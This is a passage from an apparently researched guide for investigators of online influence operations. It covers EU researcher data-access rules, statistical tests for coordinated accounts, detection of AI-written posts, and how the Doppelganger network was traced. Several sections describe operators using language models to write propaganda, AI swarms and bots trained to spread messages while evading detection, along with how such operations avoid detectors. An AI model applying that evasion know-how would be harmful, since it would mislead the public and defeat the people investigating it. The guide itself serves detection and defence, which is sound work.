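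X then had to draw up a plan to fix the problems. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (July 2026), X has promised to give eligible researchers public data free of charge, process applications faster and change its terms on scraping. It has also promised to improve its public library of advertisements, which investigators can use to look for paid posts.

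X has six months to do this, until mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators found the proposed changes only partly adequate, and considered the whole plan insufficient because of weaknesses in how X meant to audit them. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. As of early December 2026, X has promised researchers free access, but its deadline has not yet passed.

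The courts could also overturn the decision. X is asking them to annul the fine, and the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A researcher who scrapes X today is relying on the Commission's interpretation of the law, which judges have not yet reviewed.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. When it listed its enforcement work on researcher access in May 2026, the only completed cases were the fine on X and an agreement with AliExpress, the online marketplace. In December 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions legally binding (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to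 report illegal content*, 2026), but these do not help researchers.

### The procedure for non-public data

Public posts can't show who saw a campaign or which accounts the platform has already removed. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request this kind of information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives examples such as networks of connected accounts, what individual users saw, how the platform targeted advertisements, and archives of moderated content and accounts, but researchers may request other data too. Login records would be especially valuable for showing that one person ran 50 accounts, though they are personal data and the applicant would need a strong case.

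The procedure opened in late October 2025 and works as follows.

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, separately for each platform. They must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers in the EU can apply through their own national regulator, which gives an opinion, but the decision remains with the platform's regulator.
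3. Within 80 working days, that regulator either sends the platform a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
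5. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline.

Eighty working days is 16 weeks, so a researcher who applied on 24 June 2026, the first day of ISD's count of Matryoshka posts before Germany's state elections, might have waited until mid-October for a decision, weeks after the vote. If the platform asks for changes and then for mediation, and everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 33 weeks. The procedure is much better suited to studying a past campaign.

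Platforms can cause further delay. A platform that believes a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to a lawyers' article on Mondaq.

So far the procedure has produced very little. Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By 16 September, more than ten months after the procedure opened, regulators had not approved a single application, according to notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

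Goanta and Iamnitchi were among the first to apply. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they could not reliably get through TikTok's interface and for non-public material, such as posts that users had reported. The Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 after finding that they failed five of the seven conditions.

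Some of the reasons were technical. The researchers could not prove that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They had also not said enough about data security, their independence or why they needed each type of data. Two of them had taken part in a pilot for the procedure, so a team without that experience would probably find it even harder. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating the application as a legal case that a whole university prepares, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They acknowledge that they applied before the regulators had published much of the guidance that later applicants can use.

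### Who can use these rights

An anonymous volunteer has no realistic chance of becoming a vetted researcher, because they would have to register on the EU website and prove that they belong to a research organisation. The right to public data looks more promising, since the Commission has confirmed that applicants need no affiliation. But a volunteer still has to disclose their funding and explain how they will protect the data, and some platforms ask for more on their forms than the law requires. Doing this convincingly under a pseudonym seems very hard. A volunteer could scrape public posts without applying, but if the platform blocked them, they would have to identify themselves to it or stop.

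Volunteers can work with a university instead, as antibot4navalny and dTeam have with Clemson. The volunteers find suspicious accounts, and the university applies for data. This works less well for non-public data, because vetted researchers are not allowed to show it to anyone outside the approved application. The university could publish its conclusions, but the volunteers could not check them against the data.

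A small nonprofit has a clear right to public data, and the law specifically mentions researchers at nonprofit bodies. It may also qualify for non-public data. In a talk, Weller described the vetted procedure as limited to academic institutions, but Coimisiún na Meán's guidance also allows for civil society organisations that carry out scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. The greater obstacle is the work of applying. A group of four people is unlikely to employ a data protection officer, and it must apply again for each platform. Anyone it recruits halfway through also needs a new application. Firms like Graphika and CheckFirst face a different problem, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests and declaring such interests is not enough.

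Researchers outside the EU can use both routes if they study risks within the EU. For non-public data, they have no national regulator of their own, so they must apply directly to the platform's regulator, usually in Dublin. Sending personal data outside the EU requires further legal safeguards. Under the rules, this is one reason a decision may take longer than 80 working days.

The subject of the research is a stricter limit, because the DSA gives researchers a right to data only for studying risks in the EU. A Malaysian university that wanted to study the Turkish company's fake accounts solely because of their effect in Malaysia would have no such right, nor would researchers in the Central African Republic studying Russian radio scripts there. British researchers can use the DSA to study risks in the EU, but not purely British ones. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving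 access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), a taskforce set up by a government-funded research programme concluded that researchers in the UK still face significant barriers.

### Privacy and security

Platforms opposed these rules while the EU was drafting them. They argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. The 2018 Facebook data scandal gave this argument some support. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic, who had collected it through a quiz app.

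According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. X, for example, offered researchers access equivalent to its Pro tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. X also refused access to researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission responded that X itself had to make sure that data transfers abroad complied with EU privacy law.

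The privacy argument is weak for public posts, but researchers still have to protect the data they collect, because a list of suspected bots can easily include real people with unusual habits.

The argument for restricting access is much stronger for non-public data. A record of everything someone has watched can reveal their health or their politics. Details of how a platform detects fake accounts would also help the people running them avoid detection. To address these risks, the EU lets the regulator set conditions for each request. For example, it can require researchers to work inside a secure system that records what they do and prevents them from copying the data. Platforms can't refuse a request simply because sharing the data would be bad for business.

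These safeguards are reasonable, but they make investigators' work harder. Vetted researchers can't share the data with peer reviewers, so others can check less of their work than they could if it relied on a list of public posts. The regulator also has to publish a summary of each request it sends to a platform, naming the platform and research topic and describing the data. A researcher studying an operation that is still running should word this summary carefully, since the operators can read it.

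### ChatGPT as a search engine

By September 2026 the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, alongside Google and Bing. The DSA has no category for large AI services, and ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. Researchers can now use Article 40 to request data from OpenAI as well as from social media companies.

The right to public data may not add much, because ChatGPT has no public feed and people's conversations are private. It might protect a researcher who uses software to ask ChatGPT the same questions every day and record which websites it cites. The researcher could then measure, for instance, how often its answers about an election rely on the pro-Russian sites in VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* report. But it is debatable whether an answer to one user counts as publicly accessible.

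Non-public data could be far more useful, because it might include operators' prompts. Coimisiún na Meán advises that researchers can request any type of data if they meet the conditions, and the Commission's examples include archives of moderated accounts. OpenAI's records of accounts it banned for running influence operations seem to fit that description.

A request for every user's prompts would almost certainly fail, since applicants may ask only for what they need. A researcher would have a better chance of getting prompts from accounts that OpenAI had already banned for targeting a particular European election, with bystanders' personal details removed. OpenAI could object that the records would reveal how it catches operators, but it would then have to propose an alternative, such as access inside a secure system or a dataset with the detection methods removed.

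OpenAI might also argue that the law covers only ChatGPT's search function. If regulators agreed, they could exclude a prompt asking for 20 angry comments in German, which is the kind of evidence investigators most want. The right covers only designated services, so it would not help anyone obtain the same records for Claude, which was not among the designated search engines in September.

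## Testing whether accounts are coordinated

After collecting the posts, investigators can test whether the accounts behind them are working together. They don't have the platform's login records, so they have to look for publicly visible similarities between the accounts, then work out how much of the similarity could be coincidence.

### The procedure

1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts are likely to share, such as a link, a phrase, an image, the minute they post or the week they joined.
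2. Count how often each pair of accounts shares it, and connect the pairs that do. For links and phrases, investigators often count only posts that appeared close together, say within an hour.
3. Set a threshold and drop the weaker connections. The threshold should be higher than the overlap that independent accounts would produce.
4. Look for clusters, meaning groups of accounts with many connections to one another.
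5. Read what the accounts in each cluster post, including posts that have nothing to do with the trace. A cluster may turn out to be a fan club or a newspaper's regional editions.

Reading posts by hand can also turn up stronger evidence than the original trace. In 2024 the researcher Elise Thomas suspected that AI was running dozens of pro-Trump accounts on X. According to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), she confirmed this by looking for "refusals and confessions", posts in which the model had refused a request or showed that the text was AI-generated.

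### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose 5,000 accounts each share 30 links, picking them independently from 10,000 equally popular ones. Two accounts then have 30 × 30 / 10,000 = 0.09 links in common on average, and most pairs have none.

But 5,000 accounts make about 12.5 million pairs, so even unlikely overlaps will happen somewhere. The Poisson formula, which applies to rare and independent events, gives the probability that a pair shares exactly *k* links when the average is λ:

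P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

With λ at 0.09, the chance that a given pair shares three or more links is about 1 in 8,800. Among 12.5 million pairs, about 1,420 will do so by chance, so sharing three links is not strong evidence of coordination on its own. Only about 0.6 pairs would be expected to share five or more by chance. Twenty accounts posting from the same list could form up to 190 such pairs, which would be easy to see with a threshold of five.

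In practice, some links are more popular than others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are front-page stories, and each account takes 10 of its 30 links from those. The accounts still act independently, but they now have far more links in common.

| Links in common | Chance pairs if all links are equally popular | Chance pairs if 100 links are front-page stories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1,420 | 854,000 |
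| 4 or more | 32 | 130,000 |
| 5 or more | 0.6 | 12,700 |

An investigator who kept the threshold at five shared links would connect about 12,700 pairs of unrelated accounts. Raising it to eight would reduce that to about one pair, but the investigator would then miss an operation whose accounts shared only six or seven links.

It is better to give rare links more weight. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each item by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the item. In the example, about 500 accounts share each front-page story and about 10 share each of the other links. The comparison multiplies the two accounts' weights for each link they share, so a shared rare link adds nearly seven times as much to their similarity as a shared front-page story.

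Very active accounts are a separate problem because they overlap with nearly everyone. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts whose hashtags were about equally similar, at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then simulated accounts picking hashtags at random, keeping each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity the same. In the simulations, the less active pair was that similar less than 1 percent of the time and the busier pair more than 90 percent of the time, so only the less active pair's similarity is suspicious.

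Researchers tested one method, which combines retweets, hashtags and links, on nine operations that a platform had already identified. Researchers usually score such tests by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random account from the operation above a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from nearly 1 on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's.

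A tight cluster is not proof either. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched data on 26 real operations for clusters, using seven types of trace, such as hashtags, links and replies. They found unusually dense clusters in almost every network, whether or not the accounts in them belonged to the operation. When they combined the traces, the operation's accounts typically made up only 4 to 22 percent of the cluster, depending on which timing patterns the researchers attributed to chance.

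The best safeguard is a comparison group of ordinary accounts that discuss the same subject at the same time. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Pantè and others added such a group to earlier work suggesting that different states had coordinated their operations, and the statistical evidence for that coordination disappeared. Comparison groups are expensive, though, because most of the posts researchers must collect come from people nobody suspects, and X now charges for bulk access.

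### The pro-Trump network on X

The volunteer group Bot Blocker (antibot4navalny), which usually works on Russia, studied more than 1,360 X accounts that had promoted the Trump administration's agenda for ten months. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* describes the traces the group used, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

About 80 percent of the accounts dated from September and October 2024, the last weeks before a presidential election, when real supporters also had a reason to join. The Insider does not report what share of ordinary pro-Trump accounts joined in the same two months. The 80 percent figure would be strong evidence of coordination if that share were 5 percent, but much weaker evidence if it were 40 percent.

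A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, faster than a person could write them. The volunteers presumably calculated this from the length of each post and the time since the previous one. This speed rules out typing, but not pasting prepared text or using a scheduling tool, as many open campaigns do. It is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that the accounts are coordinated.

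The accounts also left at least ten seconds between posts. Many accounts with the same minimum gap may be running the same software. But people rarely post twice within ten seconds, so this would be evidence of shared software only if many of the gaps were just over ten seconds.

The accounts' choice of topics is more revealing. They supported Donald Trump, but millions of people do, so this is weak evidence of coordination. They also praised Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, and opposed an Ohio bill on online gambling. Their shared opposition to the bill is stronger evidence because far fewer people post about it.

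Few groups of real supporters would leave all of these traces, so together they are convincing evidence that many of the accounts were coordinated. The evidence against any single account may be weaker, because the percentages describe the whole network and around 270 of the accounts joined outside those two months.

Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had firmer evidence about a similar network. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes 686 accounts on X that posted only replies, mostly backing Republicans. Some accidentally published parts of their instructions, such as a note that a reply supporting Trump followed "the user's request", which no real supporter would write. This network had also backed LaRose in a Senate primary, and The Insider credits Clemson and a firm called Alethea with first detecting the accounts that Bot Blocker studied. The same people may have run both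 sets, but nobody has confirmed it, and many of Clemson's accounts were older than the 80 percent of Bot Blocker's that joined in September and October.

None of these traces shows who was in charge. According to The Insider, the study nevertheless described the United States as one of the first G7 countries to use bots at home outside an election period. Connecting the accounts to the government would require separate evidence. Linvill and Warren said only that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely".

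Profile details can be better evidence of coordination than timing, because shared political views don't explain why accounts have the same date of birth. The Insider's *Networks of MAGA bots posing as Americans* reports that Bot Blocker found five groups of supposed American Trump supporters in Southeast Asia after X began showing where people run their accounts from. The largest group was based in Vietnam and had more than 200 accounts. Almost all of them claimed to be in Boston, and many had the same year or exact date of birth. Another group was seven "French men who moved to the United States", all aged 40 or 41 and all registered in Thailand.

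### When AI varies the wording

Searching for identical posts works when operators copy and paste, but a language model can write a different version of the same message for every account, in several languages, at almost no cost.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts, which promoted made-up stories among plenty of ordinary filler. Nothing was posted to Telegram. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were involved, which investigators almost never know about a real operation.

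Matching identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.36 to 0.53) when each channel used its own wording. Matching posting times had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted together, but about 0.5 when they did not. Matching shared links worked perfectly, but only for campaigns that used them.

Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. The researchers used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. This method separated the busier campaigns from real channels almost perfectly, including those that mixed English and Russian.

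The method was much less useful for quiet campaigns. In the hardest case, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign, even though the AUC was still 0.87. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, an analyst would also have had to flag about 17 percent of the genuine channels, or roughly 30.

Investigators can also ignore the text and look at what accounts do. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared 99 Reddit accounts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, with about 12,000 ordinary users. The trolls started many new threads and seldom replied to anyone. A classifier that used only this kind of behavior scored 94.9 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed trolls and false alarms, compared with 91.2 percent for one that used the text. With only three actions per account, the scores were 91.4 and 74.2 percent.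 The trolls were real operators, but they worked between 2015 and 2018, before they had language models. Even then, 18 of the 99 behaved much like ordinary users.

Accounts' posting habits can also change. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X by the company Two Six Technologies, found that the accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts now go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when sleeping. Rules that flag accounts for posting faster than a person could, like some of Bot Blocker's, will probably catch fewer accounts over time. But operators can't easily change the date an old account joined, and a campaign that wants to send readers to a website still has to post the link somewhere.

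### Experiments on AI-run accounts

Investigators may also want to know whether AI is running an account, even if they have no others to compare it with. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They trained software to tell the imitations from the originals, then tested it on fox8, a real network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams on Twitter in 2023.

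The best version of the software had an AUC of 0.72 when given one post. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised this to 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97. Investigators are therefore better off judging an account by many of its posts than by a single odd message.

But fox8 was an easy test. Menczer explains in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* that he and his colleagues found it because the programmers had been "a bit sloppy" and failed to catch some revealing posts. The bots also used models from 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detect, and expect their software to struggle with more advanced bots.

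People do worse than this software. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 86 active participants spent up to five days on a test network with 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting caught. Participants scored an average of about 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed bots and false accusations. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and the others 0.15. The participants were members of the public, not trained trackers, and the bots were not part of a real operation. Still, the language gap suggests that volunteers should be careful when judging accounts in a language that isn't their first. Combining people's reports with software worked better than either alone.

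A newer concern is AI "swarms". *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes one person running thousands of AI personas that coordinate in real time, adjust to how users respond and become part of a community over a long period. Most tests look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, so a swarm with varied members would be harder to find. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms, in which agents keep lasting roles and divide the work among themselves, from ordinary campaigns that use AI to write posts. Signs that a person edits messages or makes strategic decisions point to an ordinary campaign.

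Most evidence on how swarms behave comes from simulations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents, ten of which were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When the ten were also told who their teammates were, but not how to cooperate, they coordinated almost as closely as agents that regularly voted on a strategy together. They shared the same posts, and their messages became more alike.

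Investigators already look for these traces. But the agents had no instructions to hide, so a real swarm might leave fewer.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found coordinated campaigns on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, most of them overseen by people. These campaigns could produce thousands of posts in minutes. Such bursts are easy to notice, but nobody yet knows how well tests for coordination would work on a political swarm.

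### Real people who look coordinated

People who agree with each other share the same articles and react to the same events within minutes without coordinating. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that memes and viral trends also make strangers' posts line up. Other people do coordinate openly, as when fans agree to post a hashtag at a set time or activists hand out text for supporters to paste. A good test will correctly identify these fans and activists as coordinated, but it can't show whether they are lying about who they are, which is what makes coordination inauthentic under Meta's rule.

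Investigators need to take the same care with paid campaigners, who may openly work for a party or promote a government's views for money. Two Six Technologies leaves out accounts that say they promote pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, unless they appear to be automated. Coordination is not always political. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines more than 734,000 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, and its title describes much of their activity.

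Some groups are more likely than others to be falsely accused. In the hardest *TeleTwin* test, comparing channels by meaning wrongly flagged 29 percent of those that pass on open-source intelligence and 30 percent of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Comparing channels by wording during the Iran–Israel war showed a different bias, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies look alike even when they are not coordinated.

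People persuaded by a campaign can look like members of it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram where AI played the ordinary channels. When some of those channels began repeating a campaign's claims, the software flagged many of them as part of the campaign. It also flagged about half of the other ordinary channels, because the same model had written all the posts and they sounded alike. Investigators may have the same problem on real platforms if more people write their posts with AI.

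Bots are also rare, so even an accurate detector can flag more people than bots. Darren Linvill of Clemson told Axios, in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), that whoever you argue with about politics online "is probably a real person". Suppose AI runs 1,000 of 100,000 accounts, and a detector correctly identifies 95 percent of the AI accounts and 95 percent of the human ones. It would flag 950 AI accounts and 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

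An accusation can also discredit people who aren't named in it. In 2026 X said it had found a Chinese bot farm turning Americans against AI data centres. Linvill found at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The bots existed, but they could not be the reason real people objected to data centres.

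### What a careful report shows

Nobody can answer a statement such as "our model identified a network of 1,360 accounts". They can answer specific claims about when they joined and what they posted. A report should therefore give:

- the trace, the dates, the threshold and the number of accounts tested, including those the investigators cleared;
- the result of the same test on ordinary accounts with similar interests;
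- the evidence against each account it names, with saved copies of the posts;
- how often the method is wrong, with separate figures for different languages and political groups;
- whether the evidence shows automation, coordination, payment or deception, since one does not prove another.

Investigators should separate accounts that show several independent signs of coordination from those that are only near them in the network. They don't need to name the second group publicly. Two Six Technologies gives its models' average precision as 86 percent, so about 14 in every 100 accounts they flag are flagged wrongly. That may be good enough for estimating a trend, but a published list of 5,000 accounts would include about 700 mistakes. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that people should review their software's results before anyone penalizes an account.

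Investigators should also write to the people they plan to name, and give them the evidence and time to reply. An accused user might explain that a scheduling tool sent the posts, or that a campaign group supplied the words. The investigators can check the explanation and publish it alongside their finding. Anonymous investigators can do this too, as long as they provide a contact address and correct their list when it is wrong.

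## Establishing what AI did and who is behind the campaign

Proof that accounts are working together doesn't show whether AI wrote their posts or who is paying for them. The evidence for each usually comes from a different source. If an operator pastes a chatbot's instructions into an article by mistake, readers can see how the operator made it. But identifying the operator may require records from the company that rented out the web address.

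### Evidence that operators used AI

The firmest evidence is the instruction an operator gave the model, which outsiders see only when someone publishes it by accident. CopyCop's operators accidentally published theirs in more than 90 articles on a single website. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reproduces the prompt, in which the operators asked for a rewrite "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of these articles copied reports from two French-language outlets, *La Croix* and TV5Monde.

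The prompt also shows that the model was used to rewrite real news with a political slant. By March 2024 the network had published over 19,000 articles, and each site seemed to add new ones automatically every hour. But Recorded Future concluded that people had written a smaller number of targeted stories, including one claiming that Zelensky had bought King Charles's former home for £20 million. A single post about that story received more than 250,000 views in a day. The label "AI-powered" fits most of CopyCop's output but is misleading for some of the stories that attracted attention.

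A prompt left in a published article is direct evidence of AI use only in that article. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) combines three methods to judge a whole network of 84 fake sites from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that overlaps with CopyCop. The researchers found stray instructions on 50 of the sites and a lot of repetition between articles. They also used RAIDAR, a test that has a model rewrite an article and measures how much the text changes, because models tend to make fewer changes to AI-written text. Together, the results are good evidence that the operators used AI routinely, even on the 34 sites without a visible prompt. But RAIDAR needed an average of 95.5 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, which means few volunteers could test a dozen models.

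Graphika calls the network that recycled CGTN's articles Falsos Amigos. The logo request in one site's source code is good evidence that the operators used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make the logo. The evidence that they used AI to write the articles is weaker. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy pointed to flowery summaries full of emojis, which a person could also have written.

With video and sound, finding the original is often better than analysing the fake. The original recording of Ronald Hutton's folklore talk exposed a fake that used a clone of his voice, but it couldn't show which program had made the clone.

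A detector score is weaker evidence than any of these. Gilbert's WIRED article reported that image-analysis software gave a 99 percent likelihood that Flux AI, an image generator, made some of Matryoshka's pictures. That number is the software's confidence score. It would mean that 99 of 100 such answers are right only if tests on similar pictures had shown this.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
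|---|---|---|
| A prompt published by mistake | That someone used a model, and often for what | Covers only the articles that contain it |
| A request in an image's web address | Which tool made the image | Doesn't cover the site's text |
| The original recording or photograph | That someone altered it | Rarely identifies the tool |
| Several tests of a whole archive | That operators probably used AI routinely | Slow and expensive |
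| A detector score | That an item deserves a closer look | Errors vary with the tool and language |
| Odd style or stiff faces | Very little | Honest people produce these too |

Operators can stop leaving the best evidence once they learn that investigators look for it. In June 2024, a month after the CopyCop report, Recorded Future (2024) found fewer traces of AI on the network's sites. But the operators kept using AI, and Recorded Future (2025) later identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3, a downloadable Meta model, that the operators were probably running themselves.

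### How often detectors are wrong

Text detectors have improved a lot. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 after reporting that it caught only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best of three commercial detectors made almost no errors of either kind, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. But they tested ordinary writing, not posts from influence operations, and the software Trokhymovych and colleagues tested on real bots was much less reliable with single posts.

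Non-native English speakers have been especially likely to be falsely accused of using AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but anyone investigating foreign accounts will read a lot of non-native English.

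Images and voices have been harder. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' AUC was 45 percent lower for images and 48 percent lower for audio than in earlier tests, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since, so an investigator should test a detector on recent examples of known origin, in the relevant language, before relying on its score.

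The rarity of items from an operation causes the same problem here as in bot detection. Suppose an investigator scans a million items, 1 percent of which come from an operation. The investigator's detector catches 95 percent of the operation's items and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

- It correctly flags 9,500 of the operation's 10,000 items.
- It wrongly flags 19,800 of the other 990,000.
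- Of the 29,300 flagged items, only 9,500, or 32 percent, come from the operation.

For nine out of ten flagged items to come from the operation, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. The detector is easier to use later in the investigation, when other evidence has narrowed the search. If half the remaining items come from the operation, the same detector's flags are right about 98 percent of the time.

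The example also assumes that nobody outside the operation uses AI, which is no longer realistic. If ordinary people made 10 percent of the other items with AI, and the detector caught 95 percent of those too, it would flag about 121,000 items, and only 8 percent of them would come from the operation. Most of the rest would be correctly identified as AI-made, but the people who posted them may only have wanted help with spelling or translation. Content made without AI can also be deceptive, as Matryoshka's hand-designed graffiti shows.

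### Degrees of attribution

Attribution means naming the people or organization behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. An investigator may show that one team runs several websites without knowing the team's country, or may know the country but not whether its government is involved.

Recorded Future graded its confidence in each of its findings on CopyCop. It judged that twelve websites "almost certainly" had the same operators, because they reused security certificates, page designs, invented authors and hosting. It judged that the network was "likely" run from Russia and "likely" aligned with its government. The evidence included a server in Russia and other Russian operations that promoted CopyCop's stories.

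American intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 percent. Companies that use these words may not mean the same ranges, but doubt can accumulate quickly when one judgment depends on another. Suppose there is a 97 percent chance that one team runs a set of sites, a 70 percent chance that such a team is in Russia, and a 70 percent chance that a team there works for the state. The chance that all three are true is about 48 percent. A headline naming the Kremlin would then be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step is probable on its own.

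### How investigators traced Doppelganger

In the Doppelganger case, outsiders, police and leakers each supplied a different part of the attribution. In 2022 the German news site T-Online uncovered some of the network, which prompted EU DisinfoLab (2022) to investigate. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues found copies of at least 17 media outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, and named the operation Doppelganger. Their partner Qurium examined the technical side and listed more than 50 web domains in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*.

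On a fake *Washington Post* website, FBI agents found articles under a real reporter's name and photograph, and menu links that led to the real newspaper. Readers needed the full link to see an article. The site's basic address showed a blank or error page, and search engines generally didn't list the articles. The agents recovered six from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

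Readers reached these sites through a chain of redirects, which Qurium followed for nine months using data from antibot4navalny among other sources. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024), in *Inside Doppelganger*, tell how they traced one link, posted by hundreds of accounts on X, to a fake *Spiegel* article about pensions and weapons for Ukraine. For a German reader, the chain worked like this:

1. The reader clicks a meaningless-looking link to a disposable domain. The operation had thousands of these, because platforms kept blocking them.
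2. That domain sends the browser to an intermediary. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) gives a ratio of about 50 intermediaries to 1,000 disposable domains. CORRECTIV's estimate was about a tenth.
3. The intermediary sends the browser to one of four domains running Keitaro, a program that advertisers use to track and sort visitors. It checks where the reader is.
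4. A reader in Germany gets the fake article. A visitor from elsewhere gets a random website.

A moderator checking the link from another country would therefore see nothing wrong. To follow the chain, an investigator has to appear to be browsing from the target country, record every redirect, and look up who hosts each domain. When reporters showed the *Spiegel* link to the head of Aurologic, a German network company, he traced it himself and was surprised to find that it led through his network.

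The third stage gave the best evidence of common control. Thousands of links led through just four domains, and one customer of the German company Hetzner ran all four on its servers in Finland. The hosting companies at the start of the chain were weaker evidence. Qurium connected several of them to Aeza, a provider in Saint Petersburg, but they also served people who spread malware and sold stolen credit cards.

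In a later CORRECTIV investigation, *Doppelganger*, Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) report that someone had accessed the Hetzner accounts from an internet address belonging to Voentelekom, the Russian defence ministry's main telecoms provider. The same address had been used to access servers belonging to Keitaro's maker and to Kehr, a service that hid the real destination of links. They concluded that either the companies running Doppelganger shared the ministry's connection or a ministry employee had logged in. Both explanations point to the Russian state, but neither shows who gave the orders.

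### What police records and leaks added

In September 2024 the US government seized 32 of the operation's domains. An FBI agent set out the evidence in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), using records that volunteers could not have obtained lawfully.

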